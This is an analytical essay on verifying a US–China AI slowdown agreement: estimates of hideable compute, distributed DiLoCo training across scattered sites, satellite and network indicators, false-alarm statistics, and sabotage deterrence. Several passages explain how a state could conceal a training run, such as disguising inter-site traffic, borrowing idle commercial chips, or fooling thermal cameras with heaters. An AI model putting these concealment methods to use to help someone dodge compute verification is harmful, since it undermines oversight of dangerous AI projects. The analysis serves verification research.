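Hydroelectric power produces no exhaust and needs no fuel. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. One of its worst cases is a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam. The dam would provide both electricity and cold water, but it would appear on maps, and the electricity used by the chips would no longer reach the grid. At Omaha's expected ratio for 2028, 500,000 H100e would need about 220 MW of IT power. With Horinger's current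 mix of chips, they would need more than 1,000 MW, a loss that would be very noticeable at most dams.

### How much a covert project could divert

The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity from such an agreement. The estimate comes from a passage of its analysis quoted in the comments on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement, that both governments act competently, and that the United States gets no "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The diversion would therefore count as a success even if American officials strongly suspected a secret project.

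The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100e, before any allowance for later detection. The scenario itself uses a smaller covert project of about 500,000 H100e, out of a world total of roughly 200 million at the start of 2029. If that total is the right comparison, the median is 0.75% of it and the scenario's project is 0.25%. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the agreement's enforcers could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is close to the top of the group's range, so it is better read as a bad case than as the central estimate.

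All these numbers depend heavily on judgment. The AI Futures Project says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

Smuggling data provide a partial check on the AI Futures Project's estimate. Epoch estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e have been smuggled, equivalent to 1.4% to 7.9% of the 20.2 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Even the low end is about as high as the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The project's estimate could still be right, because smuggled chips are spread among many buyers and its scenario assumes much better enforcement than there has been so far. But if an agreement began with enforcement as weak as today's, 1.4% could easily be too low.

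### How long it could stay hidden

Alexander reports that the hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) and gain a decisive advantage. This estimate reflects how slowly the project would progress with so few chips, not how long it could escape detection.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly training methods improve. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e go to AI research and development, 200 times as many as the covert project has. If methods improved sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, a developer could overcome a 200-fold disadvantage in about three years. If they improved only 1.7-fold a year, it would take ten years. These figures only show how sensitive such estimates are to the rate of improvement, because matching an earlier training run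 is a different goal from starting an intelligence explosion.

The slower rate has some justification, because the agreement in the scenario deliberately restrains research on methods while letting computing capacity grow. A reader commenting on the scenario objected that researchers may still find a far more efficient way to train AI, and that restricting large data centers would then do little good. This is probably the most important disagreement about hidden sites, because such a discovery could make even the undetectable 1,000 H100e site dangerous.

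The AI Futures Project thinks outsiders would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100e by 2040, and is more confident if there are better verification technology and reliable lie detectors. This is an informed opinion, not a measured detection rate.

The formula for informants also works here, with years in place of people. The table shows its results if observers have the same chance of discovering a project each year.

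| Chance of discovery per year | Two years of construction | One 90-day training run | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 1% | 26% |
| 10% | 19% | 3% | 65% |
| 30% | 51% | 8% | 97% |

The yearly rates are only illustrations, and nobody has good data for choosing among them. If each member of a staff of 300 independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing the project each year, the yearly rate would be about 3%. The real rate would also change over time, and would probably be highest during construction, when thousands of people know about the site and satellites can see the open ground.

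The known cases are a poor guide to the true rate because they include only programs that somebody discovered. A program that stayed secret for 40 years, or is still secret, wouldn't be among them, so Iran's 15 years can't be treated as typical.

Still, at any of these rates, a state would be much more likely to hide one training run than a long program. Using an existing commercial data center would avoid the two years of construction. At a 10% yearly rate, such a project would have about a 3% chance of exposure before the end of a 90-day run, compared with 21% for a project that had to build its own site first.

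## Spreading a training run over many sites

A state that doesn't want to risk building one large secret site can divide a training run among several smaller ones. American developers have already trained leading models across several clusters connected by very fast links, and newer methods can work over links hundreds of times slower. Ten medium-sized sites could probably train a large model together, but the evidence for a hundred small ones is much weaker. Splitting up the chips makes each building harder to find, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips or the total power they use.

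### Why training chips usually sit close together

In ordinary training, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different text. After each step, the group calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections with one entry per parameter. The groups average their gradients, apply the same corrections, and start the next step together, so one slow or broken group delays all the others.

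A model with a trillion parameters needs a trillion corrections per step. At 16 bits each, they take up 2 terabytes (TB). If a step takes 10 seconds, every group has to send 1,600 gigabits per second (Gbps) and receive as much.

Large models also don't fit on one chip, so developers divide each copy among many. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2025), a white paper from China's Purple Mountain Laboratories, compares the network links needed for different ways of dividing the work. Chips that share the work of a single layer must respond to one another within microseconds, so they have to be in the same server. Chips that hold successive layers need only tens of Gbps, so the first half of a model can be in one city and the second half in another. Averaging gradients across a cluster of a thousand chips takes hundreds of Gbps.

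Distance matters less than bandwidth for the slower exchanges. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 km of fiber. That delay hardly affects a 10-second training step, but it is far too long for chips working on the same layer.

### DiLoCo step by step

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", greatly reduces the traffic between sites. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe the method, which they developed at Google DeepMind:

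1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps, usually 500 in their experiments, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference is a single correction that sums up all 500 steps.
4. The sites average their differences, and an "outer optimizer" uses the average to update the shared model. It also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, so the model moves further in directions on which the sites keep agreeing.
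5. Every site receives the updated model and starts again.

With M sites, the third and fourth steps are:

average difference = (1 ÷ M) × sum over all sites of (old parameters − site's new parameters)

new shared model = outer optimizer (old parameters, average difference)

Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training that used the same amount of computing and 500 times as much communication. But their largest model had only 400 million parameters.

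In later versions, Google's engineers divide the model into fragments and send one at a time while training continues, because sending every site's whole update at once briefly overloads the links and then leaves them idle. In Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, the sites also stop waiting for one another. A central program merges the updates that have arrived and leaves out any site that is offline. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes using 24 fragments and synchronizing each of them every 24 steps.

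### How much bandwidth the sites need

As *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) points out, one synchronization moves as much data as one step of ordinary training. The saving comes from synchronizing less often, and compression adds to it:

average bandwidth = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (H × time per step)

The table applies this to a trillion-parameter model with 10-second steps. Each site sends one update per synchronization and receives a merged update of the same size.

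| Synchronization | Bits per parameter | Data sent each time | Time between synchronizations | Average bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 16 | 2 TB | 10 seconds | 1,600 Gbps |
| Every 24 steps | 4 | 0.5 TB | 4 minutes | 17 Gbps |
| Every 100 steps | 4 | 0.5 TB | 17 minutes | 4 Gbps |
| Every 500 steps | 4 | 0.5 TB | 83 minutes | 0.8 Gbps |

Compressing the updates to 4 bits barely affects the model's performance. In Google's test on a 2-billion-parameter model, it raised the error on unseen text by 0.09%. Compressing them to 2 bits raised the error by 32%, so developers can't keep shrinking the updates this way.

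Synchronizing less often makes the model somewhat worse because the copies drift apart. In the 2023 experiments, perplexity was 2.9% higher with 1,000 steps between synchronizations than with 50. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a larger increase for a small language model trained on four machines. Synchronizing every 512 steps instead of every 128 cut traffic from 141 to 36 gigabytes but raised perplexity from 33.3 to 36.0.

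The number of copies probably limits concealment more than bandwidth does. Douillard and colleagues found that going from eight copies to 64, with eight times as much computing, improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The 2026 tests also gave slightly worse results with 16 copies than with eight, though Google's engineers expect larger models and more training text to reduce the loss. A state could get around this limit by linking neighboring buildings in groups of ten with fast fiber and treating each group as one site, but it would then need much better links within each group.

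### The largest runs so far

Frontier developers have trained models across several clusters without DiLoCo. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* cites Google's account of training its first Gemini models at multiple sites, with groups of 4,096 chips that synchronized at every step. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. That model probably took more computing than GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so multicluster runs are already among the largest training runs.

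These developers can afford very fast connections. Microsoft says its private network for AI data centers supports up to 400 terabits per second. That is 250 times the 1,600 Gbps in the first row of the table, although it is the total for the network rather than the speed of one link. A state with a few large campuses and its own fiber could therefore train across them using ordinary training methods.

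Runs over slower connections have been much smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. The run was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional synchronization. The paper doesn't give the amount of training text, so outsiders can't calculate the total computation.

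Other groups have trained models over the public internet. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 groups of eight H100s across three continents. Covenant-72B, from 2026, is probably the largest such model, and its developers let anyone with suitable hardware join the training run. The operation counts in the table are estimates, based on six operations per parameter per token.

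| Run | Parameters | Training text | Operations | Compared with DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10²² | 1.4% |
| Google, four regions | 12 billion | Not disclosed | 7.2 × 10²² if 1 trillion tokens | 1.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ | 11% |

Training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much computing as training Covenant-72B. Low-communication training may well work at that scale, but nobody has publicly demonstrated it.

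The loss of efficiency in these runs seems modest. Communication took up between 4% and 17% of INTELLECT-1's time, depending on how far apart the machines were. In Google's tests, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training. After further training of a 5-billion-parameter model, the Decoupled DiLoCo version scored 18.6% on a difficult knowledge test, against 21.4% for the ordinary version, but did better at mathematics.

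Other studies of DiLoCo have had mixed results. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) supports using the method for larger models, and its lead author also helped lead Google's work on Decoupled DiLoCo. But the version tested in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) did worse than ordinary training, according to the 2026 Google paper.

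Home computers are still not a serious substitute for data centers. Each DiLoCo site has to hold a full copy of the model. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 TB, the memory of 200 H100s. Sending one compressed update over a home connection that uploads at 50 megabits per second would take 22 hours. Thousands of small machines could instead split the model's layers among themselves, but they would then have to exchange data during every step.

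### China's claim of 98% efficiency

In December 2025 China announced the Future Network Test Facility (CENI), a research network with 55,000 km of optical fiber linking 40 cities. Project director Liu Yunjie claimed in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* that the network lets computing centers spread over about 2,000 km work together at 98% of the efficiency of a single center (Gizmodo, 2025).

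Liu's statement is weak evidence of large-scale AI training, because Liu heads the project and "efficiency" could refer to many workloads. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes CENI as a general facility for testing new kinds of networks. Planning also began long before the current AI boom, as the government listed CENI as a major science project in 2013, according to 河套网's *Future Network Testing Facility Project* (2021).

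The test that Tom's Hardware singles out as most notable was a file transfer. CENI moved 72 TB of data from a radio telescope over 1,000 km in about 1.6 hours:

72 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 5,760 seconds ≈ 100 Gbps

That is a fast connection, and much better than the 2 to 5 Gbps that Google used. Whether it would allow 98% efficiency in training depends on the model and the method:

efficiency = computing time ÷ (computing time + time spent waiting for data)

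If each step takes 10 seconds, a 10-billion-parameter model that synchronizes every ten steps at 16 bits would pause for 1.6 seconds after every 100 seconds of computing, so it would be computing 98% of the time. A trillion-parameter model that synchronizes at every step, also at 16 bits, would pause for 160 seconds after every 10 seconds of computing, so it would be computing 6% of the time. Sending 4-bit updates every 100 steps would raise the larger model's share to 96%, or higher if training continued during the transfers. Liu's figure is therefore believable for some kinds of training, but it doesn't show that China can train a frontier model this way.

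Similar caution applies to an earlier claim about CENI in Zhang's *China's 'high-speed rail for computers' will boost AI development*, which reports delays of less than 20 microseconds. Light travels only about 4 km through fiber in that time, so this can't be the total delay between distant cities. It may be the variation in delay, or the time the equipment adds.

Chinese researchers have tested training over long distances. Zhou and colleagues mention a run that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two telecom companies carried out across 1,500 km, but complain that groups doing such work disclose few details. *Di-PS*, by Li, Chen and colleagues from the same laboratory and other institutions, presents a system for training language models across clusters with different hardware.

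China also has ordinary reasons to want this technology. Zhou and colleagues describe the country's advanced AI chips as scarce, of many types, and scattered among cities because local governments funded many data centers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *数算融合网络技术发展研究*, recommend large-scale cooperation between sites to make up for limited computing power at each one. An observer who found a multi-site run in China therefore couldn't treat it as a sign of concealment.

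### What observers could still detect

Suppose a state spread 100,000 H100e over several sites. If the chips were H100s, they would need about 150 MW of IT power in total. Ten sites would need 15 MW each, still above the size at which satellites have a good chance of spotting a data center. A hundred sites would need 1.5 MW each, and their cooling equipment would look much like a hospital's or a hotel's. Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training among the trends that make limits on computing harder to enforce.

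| Indicator | Effect of spreading the chips |
|---|---|
| Size and cooling of each site | Much weaker for small sites |
| Swings in power use | Weaker, because sites needn't pause together |
| Total power use | Unchanged, but spread over the grid |
| Chip production and imports | Unchanged |
| Network traffic between sites | Stronger, but easy to disguise |
| Number of people involved | Probably larger |

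Training with Decoupled DiLoCo weakens the pattern in a run's power use, because a failure affects only one site and the others keep working at their own pace. When Meta trained Llama 3, a broken chip could stop the whole run.

Spreading chips over many sites doesn't change how many there are, so chip accounting still works. But 100,000 H100e is less than 6% of the roughly 1.8 million that China probably had at the end of 2025, and estimates of smuggling alone vary by more than a million. An analyst would be much more likely to notice a project ten times as large.

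**Network traffic.** Inside a data center, the pattern of training traffic differs so much from that of ordinary cloud traffic that Alibaba Cloud designed a separate network for it, according to *面向大模型时代的网络基础设施研究*. Spreading a run over several sites sends some of this traffic outside the data center, where an intelligence agency might intercept it.

In the trillion-parameter example, a site that synchronized every 100 steps would send 0.5 TB every 17 minutes. Over a 100 Gbps link, each transfer would take 40 seconds. If several supposedly unrelated sites sent bursts of the same size at the same times, an analyst with access to the cables would have good reason to suspect that they were sharing a training run.

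Sending the model in fragments turns those bursts into a steady flow of about 4 Gbps, or 43 TB a day. Google adopted equal-sized fragments to avoid overloading its links, but they would also help an operator hide the run. A commercial data center could easily send that much data for backups or video. The operator could also encrypt the traffic and add meaningless data to disguise its pattern. An unusually fast private link to a small, obscure building would be harder to explain, but a foreign observer would have to learn about it from a contract, an informant or someone at the network company.

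A training run spread over ten sites needs guards, technicians and suppliers for each one. If observers had a 3% chance of discovering any given site in a year, and the chances were independent, they would have a 26% chance of discovering at least one. But each site could look like an ordinary small data center, and most of its staff wouldn't need to know about the others. Discovering one site would expose the project only if investigators could follow its network links or find someone who knew the whole plan.

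A state may not need to build any new sites, because it could borrow idle chips from many commercial data centers. This would leave even less for satellites to find. Google's engineers also tested adding extra chips when they become available for only part of a run, as they might at night. Adding up to three times the usual number for half of the computation cut the training time by 38% without harming the results. In another test, the engineers combined two generations of Google's chips in one run.

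### Whether reinforcement learning is easier to scatter

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own best answers, may be easier to spread over many sites than earlier stages of training. Generating the answers is inference, which each site can do without communicating with the others. The sites only have to send text to a central training site and receive updated models from it.

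These sites could be much smaller. At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1 TB, which fits in the memory of 13 H100s, while training needs the memory of about 200. Sending each site a new copy every hour would take 2.2 Gbps. Sending back a billion tokens of text an hour, at 4 bytes each, would take only about 0.01 Gbps.

Published work supports spreading a training run over many sites, but only at a small scale. In 2025 Prime Intellect used machines around the world to generate answers for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, while a central cluster did the training. The system worked, but the model was only slightly better than the one it started from. This is good evidence that developers can organize such a run, but it gives little reason to think the run would produce a leading model.

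Chinese work is less conclusive. *基于分布式算力互联的大模型后训练成本优化技术综述* (Ning, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to cut the cost of post-training with interconnected computing centers. Zhou and colleagues also think post-training is a good use for scattered chips, but they mean companies adapting a model with a few dozen chips over about three days. A job that small would fit in one data center, so it doesn't test whether many sites can do the work of one large site.

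The developer still needs a capable model to start with. A state could train one at a large site or download an open one, such as DeepSeek's, and then improve it in secret. If generating answers took 80% of the computing in a project with 10,000 H100e, the central site would need only 2,000 H100e, few enough that analysts might well miss it in satellite images. The other sites could be ordinary data centers that also served paying customers.

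## Combining indicators and handling false alarms

A secret project split among small or ordinary-looking sites leaves only weak traces, so an observer would have to combine several. Two imperfect tests can together identify secret sites well if they are wrong about different sites. If they are wrong about the same sites, the second test adds almost nothing, and an analyst who treats it as new evidence will be far too confident.

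### Searching 10,000 buildings

Suppose a country has 10,000 large buildings, five of which are covert AI sites. A test finds 90% of the covert sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings:

true finds: 5 × 90% = 4.5

false alarms: 9,995 × 1% ≈ 100

The test sounds accurate, but only about 4% of the flagged buildings are covert sites, because ordinary buildings outnumber them by 2,000 to one.

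Now suppose analysts check the flagged buildings with a second test. It has the same error rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first:

true finds: 4.5 × 90% ≈ 4

false alarms: 100 × 1% = 1

About 80% of the remaining buildings are covert sites. In general, each independent test multiplies the odds by its hit rate divided by its false alarm rate, which here is 90% ÷ 1% = 90:

(5 ÷ 9,995) × 90 × 90 ≈ 4, or odds of four to one

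Requiring both tests to agree also misses more sites, lowering the chance of finding all five from 59% with the first test alone to 35%. An observer who mainly wants to rule out covert sites should investigate every building that either test flags. That would find 99% of covert sites but also produce about 200 false alarms.

The observer doesn't know in advance that there are five sites. If there were none, the two tests would still flag one building on average, so a single flagged building is poor evidence of a secret program. Five flagged buildings would be hard to dismiss, because chance alone would produce that many less than 1% of the time.

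Large image searches produce false alarms even when nobody is hiding anything. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped the world's commercial solar plants and onshore wind turbines from satellite images, and needed a separate model to remove false positives. Data centers look much less distinctive than solar panels. Koopmanschap and Barten sensibly recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming the findings with other methods.

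### Tests that share a weakness

The improvement from 4% to 80% depends on the tests being independent. If both tests detect large cooling units, the first in ordinary photographs and the second in thermal images, a refrigerated warehouse could pass both. The table shows what happens if the second test still keeps 90% of the true finds but repeats more of the first test's false alarms.

| Share of false alarms the second test repeats | False alarms left | Flagged buildings that are covert sites |
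|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 | 80% |
| 10% | 10 | 29% |
| 50% | 50 | 7% |
| 100% | 100 | 4% |

Even a modest overlap between indicators removes most of the confidence gained by combining them. An analyst who assumed the indicators were independent would report 80% confidence in a building when the right figure might be 29%.

Tests that use completely different data, such as photographs and utility records, can share false alarms too. Koopmanschap and Barten include refrigeration-heavy buildings among those that use a lot of power day and night, so a cold store would pass both a cooling test and a steady-load test. Checking for a feature unrelated to cooling would help more. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a large building with only trucks or loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, so a check for loading docks could rule out many cold stores. However,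 the owner of a covert site could add loading docks cheaply.

Different tests can also miss the same sites. Envision, a Chinese wind turbine maker, is building an 800 MW campus called Galaxy at Ulanqab. According to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*, all its servers share a single water loop, which eliminates the usual central chiller plants. Envision also wants its own wind farms to provide over 60% of the electricity for the first two phases. That is plausible, because 420 MW of turbines running at 35% to 40% of capacity would average 147 to 168 MW, or 61% to 70% of the 240 MW those phases need.

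If the wind farms supply the campus directly, utility records might show only the irregular remainder of its demand instead of a large steady load. Searches for chillers and for steady loads could then both miss it. Galaxy is not secret, since SemiAnalysis staff visited in September 2026, and its heat must still leave through some kind of outdoor equipment. But a state could combine the same features in a site it wanted to hide.

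Chip accounting, company finances and informants are better complements to images because they don't rely on detecting cooling or electricity use. Even if a state disguises a data center well, chip accounting can still show that 50,000 chips are missing.

### Z.ai's gigawatt data center

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt data center using only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, which relays the report, attributes it to one unnamed person, who did not give the location, cost, construction timeline or chip supplier. Huawei is the most likely supplier, because Z.ai reportedly trained its GLM-5.2 model entirely on Ascend chips.

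An observer can still check whether such a site could be full. The calculation assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 and the same computing capacity per megawatt as Huawei's campus at Horinger:

IT power: 1,000 MW ÷ 1.4 ≈ 714 MW

capacity per megawatt at Horinger: 81,000 H100e ÷ 170 MW ≈ 476 H100e

capacity of a full site: 714 × 476 ≈ 340,000 H100e

That is about 39% of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. If Huawei produced chips at a steady rate, it had made about half of that total by July, so filling the site would have required over three quarters of the year's output so far. Older chips could have filled some of the racks, but Huawei has many other customers, and even its flagship campus had taken only about 11% of its 910Cs.

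The result depends on which chips the site uses. For the next building at Horinger, which will use the newer Ascend 950 series, Epoch AI projects an extra 37,000 H100e for 135 MW, or about 274 per megawatt. At that ratio, a full Z.ai site would hold just under 200,000 H100e, or 22% of Huawei's output for the year, which would still be an unusually large share for one developer.

"Completed" therefore almost certainly means that the buildings and their power supply were ready but most of the racks were empty. Bloomberg's source also said that Z.ai had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs would use only about 2% of a one-gigawatt site's power. According to Tom's Hardware, China can build a one-gigawatt shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

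Z.ai's finances support the same conclusion without relying on estimates of chip production. At Epoch's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a full site would cost about $27 billion. Z.ai had raised billions from its stock market listing and a later share sale, and was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. It could more easily have paid for a mostly empty site, though another company may own the buildings or lease Z.ai the chips.

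Several newspapers can carry the same report, so later articles add less confirmation than their number suggests. SBS News' *중국 AI 기업 즈푸, 자국산 반도체로 데이터센터 완공*, a South Korean article, relays the Bloomberg report but says that the finished site contains more than 10,000 chips, whereas the clusters of 10,000 chips in the Bloomberg report could be anywhere. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, cites "people familiar with the matter" and adds that Z.ai had bought a software company. These people may be additional sources, or they may include the person who spoke to Bloomberg. An analyst who counted the three articles as independent evidence would make the same mistake as one who counted two cooling tests that way.

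No published satellite image seems to show the site, which is unsurprising because its location is undisclosed. Its absence from public databases is also only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 tracked sites are Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

If someone found the site, images could show how much cooling it had and perhaps how much was running. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* describes a December 2025 image of Alibaba's Zhangbei data center in which the chillers on three buildings look fully installed, but some have snow in their fan openings. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted the snow, so those units were probably idle.

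Images would not show how much computing capacity the site had. The *Satellite Explorer* entry gives Zhangbei 66,000 H100e on 85 MW of IT power, while Epoch AI's later entry, *Alibaba Zhangbei*, gives it 32,000 H100e on 169 MW. The later entry may count more buildings as running, but that can't explain why its estimate of computing capacity is lower. It assumes the chips are Nvidia's weak H20s. Epoch's newest high-resolution image of the site is still from December 2025, so a new photograph probably didn't prompt the change.

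### Hiding chips and advertising them

A rival may want to look weaker or stronger than it is. China has reasons to do both at once. Hiding restricted Nvidia chips protects the companies that supply them, and advertising Chinese chips suggests that American export controls have failed.

Companies have their own reasons to exaggerate. Chang reports that Z.ai's shares rose 37% the day after Bloomberg's report, after losing more than 40% the previous week. Nothing suggests that Z.ai planted the story, but the rise shows how much a company can gain from a report of gigawatt-scale capacity. American announcements need checking too. OpenAI said its sites in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas, could grow to a combined 1.5 GW by 2027, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* forecasts no more than 0.3 GW at Lordstown. OpenAI also withdrew from an expansion at Abilene, so estimates based on a company's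 plans can be too high even when the plans are honest.

In November 2026 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times argued that the country's AI construction is "far from opaque". Its article *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* cites a China Telecom tender for about 5,248 AI servers and dismisses as absurd the idea that smuggled American chips power the industry. The tender is useful evidence of demand. At eight chips per server, a common number, it covers about 42,000 chips, though China Telecom has yet to receive them. The argument about smuggling is much weaker, because smuggled chips could provide a quarter of the computing capacity inside China, as ChinaTalk's estimate implies, without powering the whole industry.

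Other Chinese documents from the same month point to restricted chips. UA.News' *Nvidia Blackwell systems installed at Shanghai data center* describes a Bloomberg investigation of filings with Chinese regulators. The company Shanghai Shuoyao had used a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Bloomberg traced the rack's serial number to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte but found no evidence that Megaspeed, which is linked to the data center, had diverted the rack. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

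This is unusually good evidence because the borrower had to disclose the equipment to get the loan, and the serial number came from a different company. The two records are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Although they establish that one rack exists, they are very little help in estimating how many others there are.

Actions that cost a company money are also hard to dismiss as publicity. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July 2026 to save computing capacity for existing customers, according to Tom's Hardware. A company with thousands of idle chips would have little reason to turn customers away. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories still wanted more high-end chips and had engineers adapting models to Chinese chips. Both reports fit the view that China has far too few chips for the gigawatt-scale data centers announced there, although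 neither rules out a secret government reserve of chips.

A state could fool a thermal camera fairly cheaply. Running 100 MW of electric heaters for a year would use 876,000 megawatt-hours and cost about $44 million, at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour. A real site with 100 MW of IT power costs about $3.8 billion at Epoch's rate. Because the heaters would produce both convincing heat and a matching electricity bill, these two indicators together would be no better than one. An analyst could catch the bluff by trying to trace where the site's chips came from.

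**Explaining away missing evidence.** Fear of concealment can also make a theory impossible to disprove. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a military complex in Beijing may hide a data center for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government committed to such a program would try to conceal it.

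That is true, and it makes the missing evidence less damaging to his theory, but finding nothing can never make the theory more likely. Suppose a hidden data center would leave no public trace 80% of the time, and an ordinary command center would leave none 99% of the time. Finding nothing then lowers a 5% suspicion to about 4%.

### How accurate an estimate must be

Different decisions need very different evidence.

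| Decision | What the government needs to know | When it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Setting export policy | National chip totals, within a factor of about two | Once a year |
| Penalizing a smuggler | Who supplied particular chips, and who received them | Months or years later |
| Enforcing a limit on site size | The capacity of each site, with a small error | Before the owner can exploit a violation |
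| Threatening sabotage | Which project is dangerous, where it is, and how far it has got | Before the project succeeds |

Export policy is the easiest case. Even if Huawei's 2026 output were twice Epoch's estimate, it would still be far too small to replace Nvidia's. False alarms about individual buildings also matter little here, because they barely affect the national total.

Sabotage places by far the greatest demands on monitoring. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another from racing for AI dominance by threatening to disable dangerous projects with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centers. For the threat to work, a state has to be able to recognize such a project before it succeeds, and its rival has to believe the state can do so.

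The double test from the search example leaves about five flagged buildings. On average, one of them is a false alarm, and there is a 63% chance that at least one is. The list is excellent for analysts deciding where to buy sharper images, but the test is too unreliable for a government choosing targets, which could end up bombing a cold storage warehouse.

Timing is just as difficult to determine. Epoch AI's timeline for Horinger has no entries between June 11, 2025 and March 5, 2026. A developer could have completed two 90-day training runs in that gap. Intelligence agencies can photograph a site far more often, but even daily pictures wouldn't show what was being trained inside.

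Deterrence could still work without perfect observation. A rival would hold back if:

p × L > (1 − p) × G

A rival expects to lose by starting a project if pL > (1 − p)G, where p is the chance that the other side detects and stops the project in time, L is what the rival loses if that happens, and G is what it gains if the project succeeds. If p is 90%, L only has to exceed a ninth of G. If p is 10%, L has to be more than nine times G, and losing a data center would hardly be enough if success meant lasting military superiority.

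Defenders of the strategy can answer that the most dangerous projects will need the largest data centers, which are already known, and that spies and hackers can supply information that satellites can't. They can also argue that a state can threaten known sites without searching for hidden ones. These arguments are fairly persuasive for a project that needs a million chips. They are much weaker if a rival can get dangerous results from 10,000 chips, or from a small share of a commercial data center whose other customers have nothing to do with the project.

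The threat of attack could also make monitoring harder. A company whose shares now gain 37% in a day on a report of a gigawatt of capacity would have good reason to keep quiet if the report might make it a target. Its government would also have more reason to spread its chips among many sites.
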